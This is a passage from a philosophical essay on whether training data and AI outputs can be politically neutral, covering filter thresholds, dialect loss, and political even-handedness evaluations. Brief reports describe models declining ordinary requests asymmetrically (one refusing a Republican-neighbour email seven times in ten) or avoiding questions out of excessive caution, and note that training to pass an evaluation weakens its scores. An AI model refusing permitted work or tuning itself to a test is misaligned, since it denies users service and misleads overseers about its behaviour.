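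Douglas and the defenders of neutral data therefore want to forbid much the same conduct. The argument from inductive risk does not justify slanting a corpus, but it counts against the claim that a developer who avoids slanting has used no values.

### Where to set a filter's threshold

We can make the argument exact by applying it to a filter. Suppose a classifier gives each document a probability p of being harmful, and that, for now, everyone agrees what "harmful" means. Let a be the loss from removing an acceptable document and b the loss from keeping a harmful one. Correct decisions have zero loss.

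Removing a document is a mistake only if it is acceptable, which has probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of removal is a(1 − p). Keeping it is a mistake only if it is harmful, so the expected cost of keeping it is bp. Removal is the cheaper option when

a(1 − p) < bp.

Adding ap to both sides gives a < (a + b)p, and dividing by a + b gives

p > a/(a + b).

Applying this rule to each document minimizes the total expected cost, because the total is the sum of the expected costs for each document. The threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad. It falls towards 0 as keeping harmful text becomes worse and rises towards 1 as removing acceptable text becomes worse. Only the ratio of the costs matters, so doubling both does not change the threshold.

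In an invented corpus of 1,000,000 documents, the classifier gives 900,000 a 0.02 probability of being harmful, 80,000 a probability of 0.3, and 20,000 a probability of 0.9. If these probabilities are right, we should expect 18,000 harmful documents in the lowest group, 24,000 in the middle and 18,000 in the top, or 60,000 in all. The table gives the expected errors and total costs of three policies.

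| Documents removed | Acceptable documents lost | Harmful documents kept | Cost if a = 1, b = 1 | Cost if a = 1, b = 9 | Cost if a = 10, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 540,000 | 60,000 |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 42,000 | 44,000 | 380,000 | 62,000 |
| 100,000 | 58,000 | 18,000 | 76,000 | 220,000 | 598,000 |

A developer who considers the two mistakes equally bad has a threshold of 0.5 and removes the top group of 20,000, making 44,000 mistakes in total. If keeping a harmful document is nine times as bad as losing an acceptable one, the threshold drops to 0.1. The developer then removes the middle group too, and the weighted total is 58,000 plus nine times 18,000, or 220,000. If losing an acceptable document is ten times as bad as keeping a harmful one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91, and even the top group stays. All 60,000 harmful documents remain, for a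 weighted total of 60,000, slightly less than the 62,000 that would result from removing the top group. The totals are comparable only within a column, because each column weighs the mistakes differently.

These three developers have the same documents, classifier and probabilities. They can agree on every fact and still build three different corpora. A better classifier would reduce everyone's errors, but a developer could do without a and b only if the classifier never made a mistake. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue more generally that no formal method can resolve the tradeoffs in scientific enquiry. They are responding to Brian MacGillivray, who defends the value-free ideal for risk assessment. The formula above turns a and b into a threshold, but somebody has to choose a and b.

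A developer who keeps every document, like one who removes 100,000, makes a value judgment about how bad it is to lose an acceptable document compared with keeping a harmful one. Removing nothing minimizes the total harm from these two mistakes only if the threshold is at least 0.9, which requires a to be at least nine times b. A developer who keeps everything therefore acts as if the first mistake were at least nine times as bad as the second. This may be a sensible view, especially if historians and moderators need a model that can recognize propaganda.

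We can work backwards from other thresholds too. CuraWeb's cutoff of 0.5 for English pages implies that keeping a page in another language is as bad as losing an English one, while FineWeb's cutoff of 0.65 implies that it is almost twice as bad. This assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities, which classifier scores often are not. The Apertus team's rule of removing the most toxic 5% in each language probably implies a different ratio for each language. If the cutoff fell at a probability of 0.1 in one language and 0.6 in another, the rule would imply that keeping a harmful document is nine times as bad as losing an acceptable one in the first language, but only two-thirds as bad in the second. These ratios would justify the thresholds, but the teams may have chosen the thresholds for other reasons.

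A defender of neutral data can object that a and b might themselves be epistemic. If a filter removes leftover layout code, both costs could measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting English, and accuracy alone would determine the threshold. Douglas can accept this, because her conclusion covers only errors whose non-epistemic consequences matter. But even a person who cares only about truth has to weigh believing true things against avoiding false ones, and Magnus argues that epistemology cannot determine how much weight each should get. A developer who wants the most accurate model also has to choose which tasks it should be accurate at, as the Olmo 3 team found when different test tasks produced different mixtures. The objection still has some force for filters that clean up broken text, but very little for a filter that removes abuse, because the harm to the people abused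 is not an epistemic cost.

A better reply from defenders is that a value judgment need not be contested. The trade union and the employers' association can both accept a filter that removes instructions for poisoning a reservoir, even if it also removes some chemistry lessons. The filter depends on a moral judgment, so its developer cannot claim neutrality of reasons. But the developer has not favoured either side in any dispute between the two organisations, and can still claim neutrality of aim. The inductive-risk argument does not refute that more modest claim.

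### The same threshold applied to a dialect

Disagreement is more likely when the mistakes fall mostly on one group. Suppose that 50,000 of the million documents are in a regional dialect, with 30,000 in the middle group and 20,000 in the lowest. A developer who removes 100,000 documents removes 60% of the dialect's documents, while the rest of the corpus loses 70,000 of its 950,000, or 7.4%. The dialect's share of the corpus falls from 5% to 2.2%. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed none of the dialect's documents. By deciding how bad it is to keep harmful text, the developer also decided how much of the dialect the model would be trained on.

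The classifier can produce this result without being prejudiced. If the dialect's documents in the middle group do have a 0.3 probability of being unacceptable, 21,000 of the 30,000 removed are acceptable. That is 52% of the acceptable text in the dialect, while other writers lose only 4% of theirs. If the classifier also mistook dialect words for abuse, as critics say some real filters do, the dialect's speakers would have a further complaint.

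Johnson's *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* discusses a similar problem in United States courts, involving COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS was almost twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants as future criminals as white defendants. Researchers then proved that a scoring program cannot in general meet three standards of fairness at once: equal accuracy for each group, equal rates of false alarms, and equal rates of missed cases.

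The hypothetical filter meets the standard of equally accurate scores, since a document scored 0.3 is as likely to be harmful if it is in the dialect as if it isn't. But it fails the standards on false alarms and missed cases. It removes 52% of the dialect's harmless documents but only 4% of other harmless documents, and it keeps 4% of the dialect's harmful documents but 35% of other harmful documents. The standards conflict because 19% of the dialect's documents are harmful, compared with 5% of the rest. A developer can't determine from statistics which standard to give up.

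The developer could protect the dialect by treating the loss of its acceptable documents as more serious. With b still at 9, raising a for the dialect from 1 to about 3.9 lifts its threshold to 0.3, just enough to keep the 30,000 documents. About 9,000 more harmful documents then stay in the corpus. One epistemic reason to do something like this is that models learn rare things badly. But that does not establish that a document in the dialect is worth 3.9 times as much as any other, or how much abuse its speakers and everyone else should tolerate in exchange. A defender of neutral data may prefer a single threshold, which applies the same rule to every document but leaves speakers of the dialect with a worse model.

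### Value choices inside the classifier

The derivation assumed that a classifier first produces probabilities and that a developer then weighs the costs. In *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, Karaca (2021) argues that developers often account for costs earlier, while they are building the classifier. Karaca's example is a bank that uses past records to train a program to accept or reject credit applications. The bank can lose money by lending to a bad customer or lose business by turning away a good one. Developers write the cost of each mistake into a table, and the training procedure looks for the settings that minimize the total cost. A cautious bank and an adventurous one can therefore get different programs from identical records.

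Maximising accuracy, the share of cases a program gets right, does not avoid the problem. Karaca describes why it fails when one kind of case is rare. A program that declares every patient free of cancer is nearly always right, because most patients don't have cancer, but no doctor could use it. Harmful documents are similarly rare in the invented corpus. Removing nothing gives the right result for 94% of documents, while removing 100,000 gives the right result for only 92.4%, even though it catches 42,000 harmful ones. Maximising accuracy amounts to setting a equal to b. Karaca treats this as serving predictive accuracy alone, but Sterkenburg points out that the evidence does not force anyone to count the two mistakes equally.

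Karaca also identifies measuring how well a classifier fits its test set as a step that social values should not enter. Once developers have chosen the test set and a way of scoring, they measure the fit by comparing the classifier's predictions with the labels. Deciding whether the fit is good enough, and whether the test set is fair, requires value judgments. This distinction is useful for training data because a trade union and an employers' association could disagree completely about a and b but still accept the same count of acceptable documents removed by a filter, provided they accepted the labels.

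*On Predicting Recidivism* (Biddle, 2020) finds value choices at more stages of the process, in programs like COMPAS. Developers choose how to frame the problem, which data to select, how to balance accuracy against explainability, how to define fairness, what form the output takes, and how much to disclose when the program goes into use. Defenders of neutral data have already conceded some of these, such as the choice of problem, but the selection of data is harder for them to concede. Nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, so developers use records of who was arrested again, and arrests depend partly on where the police look. The makers of a corpus also use substitutes, as the Olmo 3 team did when it used resemblance to helpful answers as a substitute for quality. Even the best available substitute may suit some writers better than others.

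### The argument from underdetermination

Inductive risk concerns how much evidence is enough. Johnson's main argument applies before that question arises, because evidence alone does not point to any one conclusion. Rogers mentions a finding that words like "football" may be frequent in abusive tweets, so a model could wrongly link sports fans with violence. In an extreme case, every abusive message in a set of labelled examples would mention football and no polite message would. A filter trained on those examples could learn to remove either insults or messages about football. Both rules fit the examples perfectly, but only the second would remove a friendly message about last night's match.

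Johnson calls the assumptions that favour one rule over the other "canons of inference". In science, the best-known canons come from the historian Thomas Kuhn, who listed accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Building on the philosopher Helen Longino, Johnson argues that the value-free ideal requires a line between these epistemic values and moral or political ones, and that nobody can draw it.

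One reason is that the choice of canons needs a justification. Kuhn's list favours theories that are consistent with what scientists already accept. Longino describes feminist researchers who favour novelty instead, because accepted theories have often ignored women. Johnson argues that if people prefer novelty for a political reason, then people who prefer consistency are also taking a political position, since they are content with the theories we have.

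Johnson's other reason is that an epistemic value, such as simplicity, can take on the politics of the context in which it is applied. American regulators approved the sleeping drug Ambien in 1992, after trials that did not account for average metabolic differences between men and women. It was simpler to treat the male body as the standard. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the dose they should have, which left many unfit to drive in the morning.

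The Ambien case supports Johnson's argument less than it first appears to. The researchers' assumption reflected a habit of putting men first, but it was also false, so anyone who cared only about accuracy had reason to reject it. The case is good evidence that political habits can pass for simplicity, but it does not establish that epistemic values are entirely political, because we can identify the mistake by appealing to accuracy, which is itself an epistemic value.

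Dotan's *Theory Choice, Non-Epistemic Values, and Machine Learning* (2021) tries to reach a similar conclusion without relying on historical cases. Dotan uses the no-free-lunch theorems, which are mathematical results about the limits of learning. Suppose a filter has learned from labelled documents and must now classify three new ones as harmful or acceptable. There are eight possible patterns of correct labels, and whatever the filter predicts for a given document is right in four of them. Averaged over all eight patterns, every filter classifies one and a half of the three documents correctly, the same as the expected result of tossing a coin for each.

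Dotan concludes that we cannot use accuracy to choose between hypotheses unless we assume something about the problem. Other epistemic values, such as simplicity, don't help, because we usually value them as signs of accuracy and would now need another reason to use them. Non-epistemic values are then natural candidates for making the choice.

Sterkenburg thinks that both Johnson and Dotan draw their conclusions too quickly. The averaging in the example gives all eight patterns the same weight, which amounts to assuming that the labelled documents tell us nothing about new ones, and nobody who trains a filter believes that. Dotan does not need this assumption, because other versions of the theorem establish only that every learning method fails in some possible situation. But they imply only that a learner needs assumptions, and an assumption is not automatically a value. An engineer may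 adopt one because it seems true of the subject. For example, someone who knows that abuse consists of attacking people, and that most football fans are harmless, has a good epistemic reason to reject the rule about football.

Johnson could ask what justifies that assumption, and what justifies the justification. David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century, arguing that we cannot prove from past experience that the future will resemble the past. Sterkenburg replies that if Hume is right, nothing can ultimately justify an assumption, including moral or political values. The lack of a final epistemic reason therefore does not oblige anyone to supply a political one.

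Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that non-epistemic judgments enter in practice, and illustrates this with a system that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten digits. Much of its design had an epistemic motive. For example, the team built in the assumption that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting in another. But they chose an error measure that made the mathematics manageable, although nothing established that it was the best one. Their examples came from post passing through Buffalo, New York, so someone had to judge that this handwriting was representative enough. The team noted some failures on writing styles missing from the training set.

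Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs with the ethical and social values that concern Johnson. If non-epistemic values are defined broadly enough to include saving money, it does, and hardly any corpus has neutrality of reasons. But a trade union would not distrust a summary of research on minimum wages because engineers had picked a convenient measure of error. The conclusion that opponents of neutrality draw from underdetermination is therefore probably true but less important than it sounds. The argument from inductive risk, which Sterkenburg says philosophers generally consider the strongest, supports their case better because it connects the choice of a threshold to harm to particular people.

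Opponents of neutrality also need to prove less than Johnson sets out to. Johnson and Sterkenburg are arguing about the learning procedure itself, and they set aside the selection of training data as a place where values obviously enter. Someone could reject Johnson's argument about learning procedures and still think that no selection of data is neutral.

### Taking whatever text is available

Rogers argues that using a convenience sample, such as whatever text is available to download, is "also a choice, an act of curation". Rogers also points out that even very large training sets leave out most of what people say and write, in reply to a reviewer who had suggested that such sets are no longer samples but the entire universe of data. A larger crawl of the same web would not fill the gaps, because some people have little access to the internet, some are better able than others to protect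 their privacy and copyright, and a great deal of conversation takes place on platforms such as Facebook that outsiders cannot copy.

Rogers points out that somebody chose not to select the data, and also asks what would justify that choice. Defenders of neutral data could rightly call the first point trivial in Ward's sense, since deciding not to select is obviously a decision, but the question of justification remains. A researcher who wants to study the web has an epistemic justification for leaving a sample of it alone. A company that uses the same sample to build an assistant for everyone has to argue either that the gaps can safely be ignored or that the benefits outweigh the risks, and weighing benefits against risks is a value judgment.

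Private information is a clear example. Rogers cites research in which GPT-2 reproduced people's contact details that had appeared on only a few web pages. Developers want a model to know facts about presidents but not the telephone numbers of private citizens. The numbers may be accurate, so developers can't justify deleting them as errors. A developer who leaves them in has put the completeness of the corpus ahead of the privacy of the people in it.

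There are also many choices about data that nobody at the company remembers making. Magnus describes a student who applies the 5% significance level because the course taught it that way, and an engineer who rushes to finish a program before a deadline. It would be odd to say that the results express their own values. The results may express the values of whoever set the standard years ago, which Magnus, borrowing Per Wikman-Svahn's term, calls "value inertia". If nobody ever considered the tradeoff, they may express nobody's values. A corpus like OPEN-1B's, built from sources that other people had already filtered, contains tradeoffs that those people made for their own purposes.

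The common claim that every dataset contains its makers' values is therefore too strong. But a threshold removes the same documents whether a developer copied it from another team's code or a committee debated it for a month, and in the invented corpus the dialect loses 60% of its text either way. Magnus thinks institutions should be able to revisit old tradeoffs when values or uses change, but he does not want everyone to reconsider every default, because that would halt work. Rudner was more demanding. He warned that scientists who make such decisions without noticing leave part of their method "scientifically out of control", and he proposed that they pursue objectivity by being precise about their value judgments. By that standard, a developer who keeps everything and calls the result neutral is less objective than one who publishes a threshold of 0.1 and explains why keeping a harmful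 document is nine times as bad as losing an acceptable one.

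## The case for approximate neutrality in outputs

Suppose the trade union and the employers' association accept that any corpus involves value judgments, and give up on inspecting it. Each can still ask the finished model to make the best case for its side on minimum wages and compare the results. People who want approximate neutrality in outputs think this comparison is what matters. They grant that no model is perfectly neutral, but think some come closer than others and that tests can show which. They want developers to achieve as much neutrality of effect as they can.

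### Degrees of an impossible ideal

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) defend this position at length in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Part of their philosophical case against perfect neutrality is that upholding the ideal already means affirming values such as tolerance and civility, which favours views that share them. They argue that aiming for the middle doesn't make a model neutral, because moderate views are political views too. Staying silent doesn't either, because it helps whichever side is already stronger.

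The rest of the case is technical. The text and ratings that developers train on are slanted, sometimes on purpose. Models also choose words partly at random, so a model can be neutral on average and slanted in a particular answer. For example, it might argue for compulsory voting in half its answers and against it in the other half, so that each user gets a one-sided answer.

Fisher and colleagues also argue that nobody could confirm that a model was neutral, since consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. But a model could be neutral even if nobody could confirm it. They concede that one kind of neutrality may be possible, in which a state avoids justifying its principles by the superiority of any one way of life, provided people accept that this restraint itself rests on values such as tolerance.

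"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It" supports the idea of approximation by quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". This fits the paper's technical argument, since a model can get closer to a defined standard even if it can never fully meet it. It fits less well with the philosophical argument that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because it is then unclear what a model could get closer to.

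The best way to judge neutrality is probably to compare models in one respect at a time. A model that writes 400 words for compulsory voting and 390 against it is more even in length than one that writes 400 and 40, and we can see this without locating the political centre. If one model is more even than another in every respect, we can call it more neutral. But if one is more even in length and the other in the quality of its evidence, somebody has to decide which matters more.

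### Eight techniques and their costs

Fisher and colleagues describe eight ways to approximate neutrality. Four concern a single answer, three concern one system's behaviour across many answers, and one concerns all the models that people can use. The table shows each one applied to a user's question about whether voting should be compulsory.

| Level | Technique | What the user gets | Main cost |
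|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | No answer | The user learns nothing, and other users may miss information about their rights |
| Answer | Avoidance | A related fact, such as which countries have compulsory voting | The fact may frustrate the user or look like an endorsement |
| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | Every reasonable view | The answer is long, weak views can look strong, and someone has to define "reasonable" |
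| Answer | Output transparency | A one-sided answer with a label admitting it | The slant can still do harm |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The same answer as every other user | The answer ignores the user's circumstances and may itself be slanted |
| System | Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches the user's own leaning | The user hears less from the other side |
| System | System transparency | A published account of the model's leanings | Users who know about a slant can still be swayed by it |
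| All models | Neutrality through diversity | A choice of models with different leanings | Answers contradict each other, and some of the models may be unsafe |

They rate each technique on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency (users' control over what information they get). No technique does well on all five, though uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on agency. None of the techniques they rate as safe gives users agency, so a developer who picks a technique is also deciding how far to protect users from content they want.

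Several of the eight approximations are not neutral in any ordinary sense. Under reflective neutrality, a model is more supportive of compulsory voting with users who favor it and more opposed with users who don't. Both kinds of transparency leave the slant in place and tell users about it, as the disclosure exception in the American rules allows. Neutrality through diversity needs models that lean in different directions, but Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which most models lean liberal. When people ask for a balanced answer, they usually mean reasonable pluralism.

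Developers also have to decide which technique suits which question. They could write a decision tree, which is easy to inspect but rigid. It can handle "Where can I vote?", but Fisher and colleagues admit that it works less well for "Is climate change caused by human activity?", because people would disagree about how to classify that question. Or developers could let users' choices between responses determine the technique, which is more flexible but favours the majority.

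Fisher and colleagues chose a desired response for each kind of question and counted how often models gave it. The main comparison covered four models from 2024 and early 2025. On 150 political opinion topics, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 took a side without disclosing it in 20.8% of its answers, and Meta's Llama 3.3 did so in 8.1%. GPT-4o refused all highly harmful political requests, while R1 failed to refuse 83% of them. GPT-4o came closest to the desired responses overall, but it also classified the answers, including its own. Two people checked 15 answers from each set of questions, with 75% agreement.

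Fisher and colleagues wanted direct answers to 48 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and GPT-4o gave them 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases and avoided the question in another 16.7%, which they describe as excessive caution. But the Declaration includes a right to medical care, and American politicians disagree about whether there is one. Someone who considers that question open would call Claude's answers more neutral.

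### How developers measure even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts, with five questions on each of 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the major American parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. On immigration, the neutral question is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. A charged liberal version includes the claim that border policy is racist, and a charged conservative version includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

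Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for one side
- declining to engage without a good reason

OpenAI reported worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and said its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers were nearly objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on charged ones. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero.

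Charged liberal prompts skewed answers more than charged conservative ones did. The models may be more easily swayed by liberal prompts, or the liberal prompts may have been more provocative. There is no unit for how charged a sentence is, so whoever writes the prompts has to judge whether two are equally charged.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations, 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same share of ChatGPT's responses were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean about one biased response in every 575 political ones, which is still low but 17 times the overall rate.

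Anthropic's test, released in November 2025, compares a model's answers to paired prompts. *Political Even-handedness Evaluation V1* (Shen, Appel and colleagues, 2025) documents the method and includes the prompts. The test has 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, according to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*. A pair might consist of requests for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, strengthens healthcare and for an argument that it weakens healthcare. A model does badly if it writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test separately measures how often a model acknowledges opposing perspectives and how often it refuses, since refusing both prompts would be even-handed but useless.

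Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) lists even-handedness scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, about 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A score of 95% on 1,350 pairs means about 68 were uneven. The score would be the same whether those 68 all favoured one side or were split equally between the two.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check. Shen and colleagues found that the two graders' ratings of even-handedness had a correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the ratings rose and fell exactly together. The graders disagreed most about Llama 4, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains why. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only said that the issue is complex, or in which one side got better evidence and a clearer structure. Claude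 marked such pairs as uneven. Both graders had the same instructions but weighted politeness and substance differently.

Later Claude models have scored as well or better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In October 2026 the company reported 99% for three newer models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site. The site found no pair count, grader or margin of error for the new figure, so it ran 36 pairs of its own. Two graders from outside Anthropic judged Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, the margins of error run from 82% to 100%, so the results are compatible with Anthropic's figure but also with a much lower one.

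The site also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined to write an email involving a Republican neighbour in seven of ten attempts, but declined the Democratic version only once in ten. Pairs are useful here because a grader who saw only one of those refusals might see it as ordinary caution.

### A newspaper's test and a different verdict

In June 2026 the Washington Post published an analysis of chatbots' answers on contested issues, about 29 of them according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026). The Post sorted answers by whether they gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning arguments, or both. ChatGPT overwhelmingly presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini overwhelmingly presented both sides, according to Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). An Israeli report, Walla's *ChatGPT מציג עמדות המזוהות עם השמאל ב-80% מהתשובות*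 (2026), says 80% of ChatGPT's answers were left-leaning.

The technology site The Decoder adds that Claude Opus 4.8 gave arguments from only the left 43% of the time and from both sides 57%. Grok 4.3, which Elon Musk has promoted as an "anti-woke" chatbot, produced more right-leaning answers than any other model tested, but its one-sided answers still leaned left more often than right. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

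These results and the companies' scores could both be right, even though Anthropic's test rated Opus 4.7 even-handed on 95% of pairs and a closely related model gave one-sided answers to 43% of the Post's questions. A model might write equally good speeches for and against compulsory voting on request, but list only arguments in favour when a user asks about the policy. It would get full marks for the speeches, but the Post would count its other answer as one-sided. Another model might describe both sides fairly but write a weak speech for one of them.

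The two methods address different complaints. The union and the employers want equal service, which Anthropic's pairs measure. A user who asks for the main considerations and takes the list as a fair summary needs the balance the Post looked for. OpenAI's test also covers this second case, since it penalises one-sided coverage, but OpenAI found little bias and the Post found a lot. Their models, questions and scoring all differed. OpenAI's grader can give a slightly lopsided answer a score close to zero, while the Post sorted every answer into one of three categories.

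Other tests measure slant differently. Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes designed to place people on a partisan scale, and found that only Grok had changed much as Washington's politics shifted. Quizzes make it easy to compare models over time, but OpenAI objects that multiple-choice questions cover only a small part of what users do. In a study described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two coauthors asked users to judge the slant, and users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as leaning left. This is good evidence about trust but weaker evidence about fairness, because people can perceive an accurate answer as slanted if it is unwelcome.

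### When balance misstates the evidence

The most serious objection to even-handed outputs is that the two sides of a dispute may not deserve equal treatment. Fisher and colleagues warn that presenting opposing views equally can mislead users into thinking a weak view is credible, a problem they call "both-sidesism." They also note that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a balanced answer may have to include worse information.

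A test of paired prompts can reward this. Suppose one prompt asks for an argument that vaccines cause autism and the other for an argument that they don't. A model that writes two equally long, confident and well-organised essays gets full marks, though one essay is false, while a model that corrects the false claim and explains the research fails. The Post's categories have a similar weakness. An accurate answer may count as left-leaning if the evidence supports a claim that mostly left-wing politicians make, and the same applies to the right.

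Defenders of approximate neutrality can reply that the test should include only open questions. OpenAI's rule against one-sided coverage, for instance, applies only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints". This restriction excludes settled questions, such as those about vaccines and the Great Wall, but many political questions have both settled and open parts. Compulsory voting raises turnout, and a model that gave equal space to the claim that it doesn't would misinform people. But whether higher turnout justifies fining people who don't vote is a question of values, and a model can reasonably present both sides. A good test would therefore have to separate the settled and open parts of each topic and grade them by different standards.

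Some parts will be hard to divide this way. Economists have studied the effects of minimum wages on jobs for decades and still disagree. A summary could give each view equal space, or space in proportion to the number or quality of the studies supporting it. If 30 of 40 sound studies found small job losses and 10 found large ones, equal space would overstate support for the second conclusion, while mentioning only the majority finding would hide a real dispute. Giving the numbers would be better than either, but someone would have to decide which studies are sound. The demand for even-handed outputs still holds despite the false-balance objection, but only for views that somebody has already judged worth hearing.

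### What an even answer reveals about the data

A model trained on unbalanced data can still give even-handed answers. During post-training, Anthropic rewards its models for answers that reflect chosen traits, including equal treatment of political viewpoints, and it repeats the instruction in the system prompt of every conversation on Claude.ai. A model trained on 900 pages against compulsory voting and 100 in favour could therefore treat both sides alike. Hall's study provides direct evidence that outputs can change while the data stay the same. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and users trusted them more.

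The inference is just as weak in the other direction. The Decoder suggests that Grok leaned left because xAI trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their outputs. That is plausible, and Arya's results also suggest that a developer's stated principles may not override what a model has already learned. But post-training or the choice of questions could produce the same pattern. To separate these causes, researchers would have to change the corpus and keep everything else fixed.

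Unbalanced training data may not bother people who care only about outputs, since users don't read it, but it still matters for outputs that the tests don't cover. A model trained on 900 pages of one side's arguments and three of the other's might learn to write two essays of equal length and tone, but it would have little to put in the second. It may also lean towards the side with more data on untested topics or in other languages. OpenAI began testing in American English, and its evidence that the same kinds of bias appear elsewhere is preliminary.

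### Choosing the test

Whoever writes a test decides which questions count as political, which views are reasonable and how balanced the answers must be. Fisher and colleagues took the idea of reasonable pluralism from John Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague. A testing team can't leave it vague, because it has to include or exclude each prompt. By relying on party platforms, OpenAI gets a defensible list for American users, but views that neither major party holds will rarely appear, and compulsory voting might not appear at all.

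The chosen topics may also miss the moments when users rely on a model most. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day touched on politics. Most people wanted information, such as how to register, but they were much more likely to ask for help with a decision when the contest was lower-profile, such as a judicial race or ballot measure. Pairs of prompts about national controversies are poor evidence of how a model handles those requests.

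Testing outputs therefore moves the value judgment from the corpus to the test, which is easier to check. The union and the employers could read all 2,700 prompts in Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, and because Anthropic published the set, either could add pairs on minimum wages, replace the grader, and run the test again. Nobody can do the same with billions of filtered documents. Two organisations that disagree about minimum wages may also still agree that a model should help both equally well.

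Some of that advantage disappears if developers train models to pass the evaluation. OpenAI built its evaluation to train its models as well as test them. That is a reasonable way to fix a fault, but it makes a high score weaker evidence of how the models handle questions outside the set. Outsiders can guard against this by writing new prompts, as the Post and The Stochastic Parrot did, though they too have to choose the issues and decide what counts as balance.

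Tests that compare left with right also miss values that the parties don't dispute. Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan School of Information, points out that companies' decisions can introduce biases beyond partisan politics. For example, a model might treat every personal problem as a matter of individual choice and hardly mention duties to parents or neighbours. It could give Democrats and Republicans the same advice on these problems and get a perfect score. Budak would like companies to make their value systems clear so that people know what they are using.

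## The case for training data chosen to teach stated values

A company can tell users what values its model has only if it knows them, and it can't learn them from an even score on political tests. People who favour openly chosen values want the company to decide on those values first. They consider neutrality the wrong goal because developers want a model to be aligned, which roughly means that it reliably does what it ought to do, and nobody can say what that is without relying on some values.

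The strong form of this argument is that neutral data cannot align a model at all. The weak form is that neutral data might produce a well-behaved model, but a developer who relies on it leaves the model's values to chance. Researchers can test the weak form by training models on different text and comparing how they behave.

### Why alignment needs a standard

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides alignment into a technical problem, how to get a system to act reliably on values, and a normative one, which values to choose. He argues that the training method may limit that choice, so he doubts what he calls the "simple thesis", some engineers' hope that they can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, suits moral theories based on maximising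 something, such as happiness. It is harder to use for teaching rights, which forbid some actions however good the overall result would be.

Other researchers have tried to avoid choosing values by having systems learn them from human behaviour. Gabriel replies that somebody must still choose whose behaviour to use, such as by deciding who counts as a moral expert or whether a system that learns from everyone should also learn from sociopaths. Gabriel's more fundamental objection is that people may be mistaken, so we can't work out what they ought to do just by studying what they do and believe. Gabriel concludes that the alignment problem "cannot be solved by inference from large bodies of human-generated data" alone.

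A model can learn what people write about voting from the corpus with 900 pages against compulsory voting and 100 in favour, but the corpus doesn't determine whether the model should offer an opinion when a user asks for one, or whether it should help a user forge a neighbour's ballot. The web contains both advice on electoral fraud and condemnations of it, and a developer who wants the model to act on the condemnations needs a reason from outside the corpus.

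The strong form is therefore right about neutrality of reasons, since no epistemic value requires a model to refuse to forge ballots. It is much less convincing about neutrality of aim. Refusing to forge ballots favours neither side of a contested question, and neither does filtering out instructions for poisoning a reservoir.

### A model that only follows its users

Defenders of neutral data can reply that alignment requires only one value, which is doing what the user wants. On this view, the developer trains the model to be helpful and, much like the maker of a word processor, leaves all other values to the user.

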